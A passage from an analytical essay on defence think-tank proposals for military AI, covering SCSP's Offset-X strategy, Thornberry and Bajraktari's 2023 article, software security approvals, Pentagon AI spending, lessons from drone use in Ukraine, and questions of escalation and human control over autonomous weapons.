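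This criticism damages the 2024 report more than the 2022 one. SCSP had already called for export controls, limits on American investment in Chinese technology and more domestic manufacturing. The 2024 report keeps the emphasis on manufacturing, but its case for AGI depends more on developing it early. If de La Bruyère is right, China could let American companies pay for the breakthrough and then compete in applying it.

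Beall (2025) told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races with China. One was a familiar struggle for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was an unprecedented race to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. SCSP's 2024 report mostly treats AGI as the next stage of the familiar contest. The distinction matters because being first to build a system that nobody can control might not benefit the winner the way coming first in a market normally does.

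The physicist Max Tegmark (2024) warned bluntly of that danger in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race for AGI. Tegmark called this "a suicide race". SCSP proposed a task force and a strategy, which was milder than a crash programme, but it also cited the Manhattan Project as an example of what the country could do.

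The best reply is that the United States cannot remove the danger by stopping alone. Sexton (2025), in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, accepted that building superintelligence is risky but argued that letting China build it first is riskier. De La Bruyère's own think tank, FDD, described even higher stakes. In testimony to a House committee in January 2026, it argued that AI would determine whether the United States and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" controlled the means to lead in virtually all technologies (FDD, 2026).

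This reply is convincing for AI that developers can control. A government that uses such systems for surveillance or war will be more dangerous if it has the best ones, and American restraint would not change its aims. The reply is much weaker for AI that developers cannot control, because it would matter far less which country had built it. Sexton's comparison therefore depends on how likely American developers are to keep control, and on whether hurrying makes that less likely.

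SCSP's task force could have studied both questions under its third job, but its fourth was to work only with "like-minded" partners. None of its four jobs involved talking to China, whose restraint would do the most to make it safe for the United States to slow down.

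## His 2023 case for faster military use of AI

In 2023 Thornberry and Bajraktari published a short article, *How AI is Reshaping the Battlefield*, in The Ripon Forum, the magazine of a Republican policy group. They wrote that the Pentagon praised AI but was slow to adopt it, and that the delay would put American forces at a disadvantage against China. The article came out soon after the second report on Offset-X, SCSP's military strategy, and borrows heavily from it.

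### From Ukraine to the Taiwan Strait

Thornberry and Bajraktari started with Ukraine, whose armed forces they called "the first to operationalize algorithmic warfare at scale". Ukrainian engineers had combined commercial satellite images, phone apps for tracking Russian troops and other data, and used AI to interpret the information.

SCSP's first report on Offset-X, *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* (2022), had described the system in more detail. The Ukrainian government moved critical data from servers in Kyiv to the cloud and obtained thousands of Starlink satellite terminals to stay online. People then reported Russian positions through a government app and a secure messaging service. The military used AI to check and process these reports before passing them to the people choosing targets.

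The main benefit of AI is that it speeds up the "kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Thornberry and Bajraktari wrote that AI helped Ukraine spot camouflaged vehicles and strike faster, which is critical against targets that move. If analysts need an hour to confirm that a shape under some trees is a rocket launcher, the launcher may have gone before the shell lands.

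They saw the same problem on a larger scale around Taiwan. They argued that to deter an invasion, the United States had to show it could find and hit large numbers of Chinese ships and aircraft in a heavily defended area. China's leaders would presumably be less willing to send a fleet they expected to lose.

The comparison holds for moving targets but is weaker for sources of information. Ukraine was defending its own towns and roads, where ordinary people with phones could see the enemy. Few people could do the same in the middle of the Taiwan Strait, so American forces would depend much more on satellites, aircraft and drones, which China would try to blind.

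### China's plans for the same technology

The PLA wants to move from what it calls "informatized" warfare, the current way of fighting, in which networks connect sensors, commanders and precision weapons, to "intelligentized" warfare. In *Offset-X*, the second report on the strategy, Lynch, Lee and colleagues (2023) list four features of intelligentized warfare: processing more information, making decisions faster, attacking with swarms, and using "cognitive warfare" to influence how people think. They expected the PLA to try to combine these new methods with its older ones by 2027.

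Thornberry and Bajraktari also described "systems destruction warfare", the PLA's plan for defeating a connected enemy. The PLA would attack the links and junctions of the enemy's network, such as communications and command posts, instead of trying to destroy every ship and aircraft. The surviving units would still have weapons but could no longer work together.

This plan complicates the article's argument, because a force that relies on AI to share data and choose targets has more to lose when its network fails. Lynch and colleagues recognised the problem and wanted small, scattered units that could make their own decisions with only occasional contact with headquarters. They also wanted a military that would defend its network but could fight on without it. Thornberry and Bajraktari mentioned resilience only briefly. A unit's AI could survive a broken link only if it ran on the unit's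 own computers rather than in a distant data centre.

### Offset-X

An offset strategy uses technology and new ways of fighting to counter an enemy's advantages at an affordable cost, according to *The Next Offset* (2025) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops in Europe as the United States and its allies, so President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, the Pentagon turned to sensors, stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Robert Work, who now serves with Thornberry on SCSP's board, led a third offset in the mid-2010s. SCSP's staff called their strategy "Offset-X" rather than the "fourth offset" because they considered their list of actions incomplete and any advantage temporary.

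The Ripon article is the clearest link between Thornberry and the Offset-X strategy, since he and Bajraktari called the strategy "our recent report" and repeated what they described as one of its central findings. Both Offset-X reports list Thornberry under SCSP's leadership but state that the staff prepared them. The second credits seven authors, none of them a board member. *SCSP's Defense Panel Releases Interim Panel Report*, which announced the strategy in October 2022, quotes Work speaking for the board. *SCSP's Defense Panel Releases "OFFSET-X"*, which announced the May 2023 report, quotes only staff and advisers.

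The strategy has five objectives:

- lower the military, economic and political costs of a war for the United States and its allies, and raise them for China
- make the PLA's investments in countering American forces less useful
- make the result of a war harder for China's leaders to predict
- move risk from people to machines, and from expensive equipment to cheap equipment that commanders can afford to lose
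- help American and allied forces operate in heavily defended areas

SCSP's staff proposed ten initiatives to reach these goals. Four concern how American forces fight: spreading out in small units, pairing people with machines, updating software faster than the enemy, and keeping sensors, communications and supplies working under attack. Three target China directly by getting information past its censors, disrupting the PLA's command systems and defeating its autonomous machines. The other three are to make equipment compatible with that of allies, cooperate more closely with companies, universities, investors and civil society, and write war plans that account for how fast factories can replace losses.

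To improve command and control, Lynch and colleagues wanted to give commanders a constantly updated picture of the fighting on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Planning software would help officers compare more options in less time. Mesh networks, which pass data between units as well as up and down the chain of command, would help keep everyone connected when the PLA destroyed part of the system.

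Lynch and colleagues distinguished two ways of working with machines. In human-machine collaboration, software helps people think, for instance by sorting intelligence or testing a plan. In human-machine teaming, machines take part in the operation, as when cheap drones scout ahead of soldiers or draw enemy fire. They wanted the armed services to design new tactics around both, and asked for the first decision aids by 2025.

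CSIS later complained that the American focus on AI, drones and cheap missiles had "crowded out" a sound idea of how to fight. It proposed starting with the task of crippling a Chinese invasion force at sea, then choosing the submarines, missiles and drones to do it. SCSP's staff had partly anticipated this objection, writing in 2022 that Offset-X was not an operational concept. Without one, the strategy is hard to test, because no one can tell whether AI is helping until someone decides what the faster decisions are for.

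Thornberry and Bajraktari wanted a command system that would be "smarter on day two of the fight" because it had incorporated the lessons of day one. For example, if the PLA jams a drone's navigation on the first day and programmers write a fix overnight, someone must approve the new version by morning for the drone to use it on the second day.

### Who writes the software, and who approves it

At the end of the article, Thornberry and Bajraktari asked the services and combatant commands to let tactical units, the ones closest to the fighting, experiment with, develop and deploy their own software. They also asked Congress to help speed up the Authorization to Operate (ATO), the security approval that software needs before it may run on a military network. Both requests closely follow the wording of the October 2022 report, so Thornberry probably did not draft those passages from scratch.

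The case for the first request is that users notice problems early. A drone crew might be the first to find that new camouflage fools its software, and a programmer in the unit could start on a fix that day. But Lynch and colleagues warned that building software that soldiers can use responsibly takes "deep expertise". Thornberry and Bajraktari left out this warning, although they did suggest that technology companies lend engineers.

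In outline, an ATO worked like this when they wrote:

1. The office responsible for the software judged how much harm a breach would do.
2. It chose security controls to match, such as encryption, limits on access and records of who did what.
3. The supplier built the controls and documented them.
4. Assessors tested them and listed the remaining weaknesses.
5. A senior official decided whether the military could accept the remaining risk, and signed the approval, often for up to three years.
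6. The office kept watching the system, and a major change could lead to another review.

A large contractor has staff for this work and can spread the cost over many products. A firm with ten employees may have to do much the same paperwork for its only product, and it cannot sell the software widely until an official approves it. Another command may then do its own review instead of relying on that approval. The imaginary firm that finds vehicles in drone video would face this obstacle in addition to the 28-month wait for production money, and getting approval would not shorten that wait.

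Thornberry and Bajraktari did not say how Congress should shorten the process, but Lynch and colleagues suggested specific changes for the Pentagon. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, could issue approvals that any other agency could adopt. Less sensitive software could face lighter requirements. A certified platform, run by the Pentagon or a contractor, could vet programs from many sources.

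These ideas would save a lot of repeated work, but each carries a risk. If every agency adopts the same approval, any mistake in the original review spreads too. If a program for scheduling truck repairs shares a network with one for choosing targets, an attacker may be able to reach the second through the first, so the repair program may need more scrutiny than it seems to. SCSP's staff acknowledged in both reports that ATOs are necessary for security. Thornberry and Bajraktari omitted that point, which matters a good deal when the enemy plans to attack the network.

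An ATO also does not show that AI works, because software can be secure against hackers and still mistake a tractor for a tank. Its accuracy must be tested separately, and a faster ATO need not weaken that testing. The request about tactical units is riskier, because a unit that writes its own software during a war may lack the time and specialists to test it properly.

The Pentagon changed its approach to cybersecurity reviews in 2025. Its chief information office started the Software Fast Track, which relies more on outside assessments, detailed lists of a program's components and automated review. In September it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, meant to replace slow, checklist-based reviews with automated checks and continuous monitoring from design to daily use. Both changes go in the direction Thornberry wanted. They will help small suppliers most if commands also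 start accepting each other's approvals.

### Spending and adoption since the article

Thornberry and Bajraktari complained that the Pentagon had asked for "only $1.8 billion for AI" in fiscal 2024. Later requests are far larger, but they do not cover the same spending.

| Fiscal year | Request | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI, as Thornberry and Bajraktari reported it |
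| 2026 | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomy together, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones |
| 2027 | $48.9 billion | AI infrastructure and projects in one part of the budget, with drones listed separately |

The 2026 figure comes from CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The 2027 figure is the sum of three lines in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), issued under the Pentagon's new name. The largest, $46 billion for computing infrastructure, would pay for government-owned systems, regional computing centres and portable units for use near the fighting. The other two total $2.9 billion.

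The 2027 request is nominally about 27 times the 2024 one. The true increase could be larger or smaller, because the ordinary 2027 budget may include more AI money and nobody knows how much computing the 2024 figure included. The 2027 money is also uncertain, because all of it is part of the $350 billion that, according to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon wanted Congress to provide through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, instead of the yearly spending bills.

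Events soon after the article supported its criticism that the military was slow. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. According to an opinion piece in Defense One (2026), the programme was "limping along" by 2025, without a permanent home or steady funding, and the Pentagon dissolved it late that year. Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion was in the base budget.

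Office work has changed much faster. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that 1.4 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, in its first five months. He said at a Senate hearing that the Pentagon's AI tools had about 80,000 users before that (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). According to his written statement to the House, users had entered 65 million prompts in total (Michael, *On Science and Technology Posture*, 2026). That averages about 46 prompts per user, or fewer than ten a month, so many users were probably trying the tools more than relying on them.

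Michael's best example was the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where nine writers used GenAI.mil to produce a full operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Such an order can exceed 2,000 pages and normally took six to nine months to write. The Pentagon had also just signed agreements with eight American companies to bring AI to its secret and top secret networks.

By 2026, therefore, it was no longer fair to call the Pentagon slow to adopt AI in general. Its progress is harder to judge on the uses Thornberry cared about most, because drafting orders faster does not show that the military can find a moving ship through jamming and decoys. GenAI.mil does make his first request easier to carry out, since Michael reported that personnel were already using it to write and debug code. It also makes the staff's warning about expertise more important, because someone can now produce a working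 program without being able to judge whether it is safe.

### Jamming and the lesson from Ukraine

A footnote to Offset-X contains the best evidence against drawing a simple lesson from Ukraine. In it, Lynch and colleagues cite a study of the war's first months by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The study found that roughly 90% of the drones used in combat were lost, mainly to electronic countermeasures such as jamming. Quadcopters survived about three flights on average and fixed-wing drones about six.

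Fast analysis of drone video is of little use if the drone has crashed. Lynch and colleagues also described soldiers on both sides sheltering in trenches and cellars. Drones and AI had made it very hard to move a large force unseen, but this had not given either side a quick victory. Thornberry and Bajraktari mentioned that future battles would involve electronic warfare, but they presented the war in Ukraine almost entirely as a success for technology.

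They would probably reply that armies should expect to lose cheap drones. If a quadcopter costs $1,500 and survives three flights, each flight costs $500, which is a small price for finding a tank. Lynch and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the losses. This reasoning works well for a front line a few kilometres away, but a drone searching for ships far out at sea needs more fuel and better sensors, and the United States could not replace it as easily.

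Another answer to jamming is to let the drone find and attack targets without a link to its operator. This might work, but it gives people less time to correct a mistake.

### Escalation, mistakes and human control

Thornberry and Bajraktari treated speed as good for deterrence and did not discuss whether it could make a war more likely or harder to stop. SCSP's staff had been more careful in October 2022. They expected better sensors to reveal preparations for war earlier, "potentially buying more time for deterrent efforts", but also saw a "temptation for preemption", because a commander who expects to lose satellites and headquarters in the first minutes of a war has a reason to strike first.

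Parts of Offset-X would reduce this temptation. If American forces are scattered and can fight without their network, China gains less from a surprise attack on that network. But the strategy also calls for disrupting the PLA's command systems, which could give Chinese commanders the same fear of waiting too long. The October 2022 report warns that a nuclear power might consider using nuclear weapons as its losses mounted, and the strategy is meant to threaten China with heavy losses. None of the ten initiatives addresses how to keep a war limited.

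The article also doesn't discuss mistaken targeting, although its authors expected AI to make analysis more accurate. Accurate targeting would be hard around Taiwan. CSIS expects China to carry invasion troops on civilian ferries as well as warships, so software would have to distinguish ferries carrying soldiers from those carrying ordinary passengers. If it examined 1,000 ships in a day and classified 98% correctly, it would still misclassify about 20.

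People could catch some of those errors if they had time. Lynch and colleagues praised an Army system called ATLAS that helps a crew "engage three targets in the time it now takes to just engage one". At that rate the crew has a third as long to check each target. Better identification could more than make up for the lost time, but the Army would have to test whether it does under realistic conditions, including when the enemy is trying to deceive the software. The simulated environment that Lynch and colleagues proposed for developing and testing AI systems could help with this.

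Thornberry and Bajraktari's only comment on human control of weapons was that AI would help commanders make decisions and manage teams of people and machines. In a short 2022 note on the subject, SCSP's staff wrote that Offset-X made no recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons, that any military use of new technology should follow the laws of war, and that the Pentagon had taken serious steps to field such technology responsibly. The Pentagon's directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not define "appropriate".

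SCSP's staff also wrote in the same report that autonomous systems "with human supervision" would be essential as the time for decisions shrank. Supervision is difficult in the conditions they predicted, because nobody can call back an armed drone once jamming cuts the link to it. Commanders therefore have to decide before launch where it may fly, what it may attack and when it must stop. The staff left the degree of autonomy for the Pentagon to explore.
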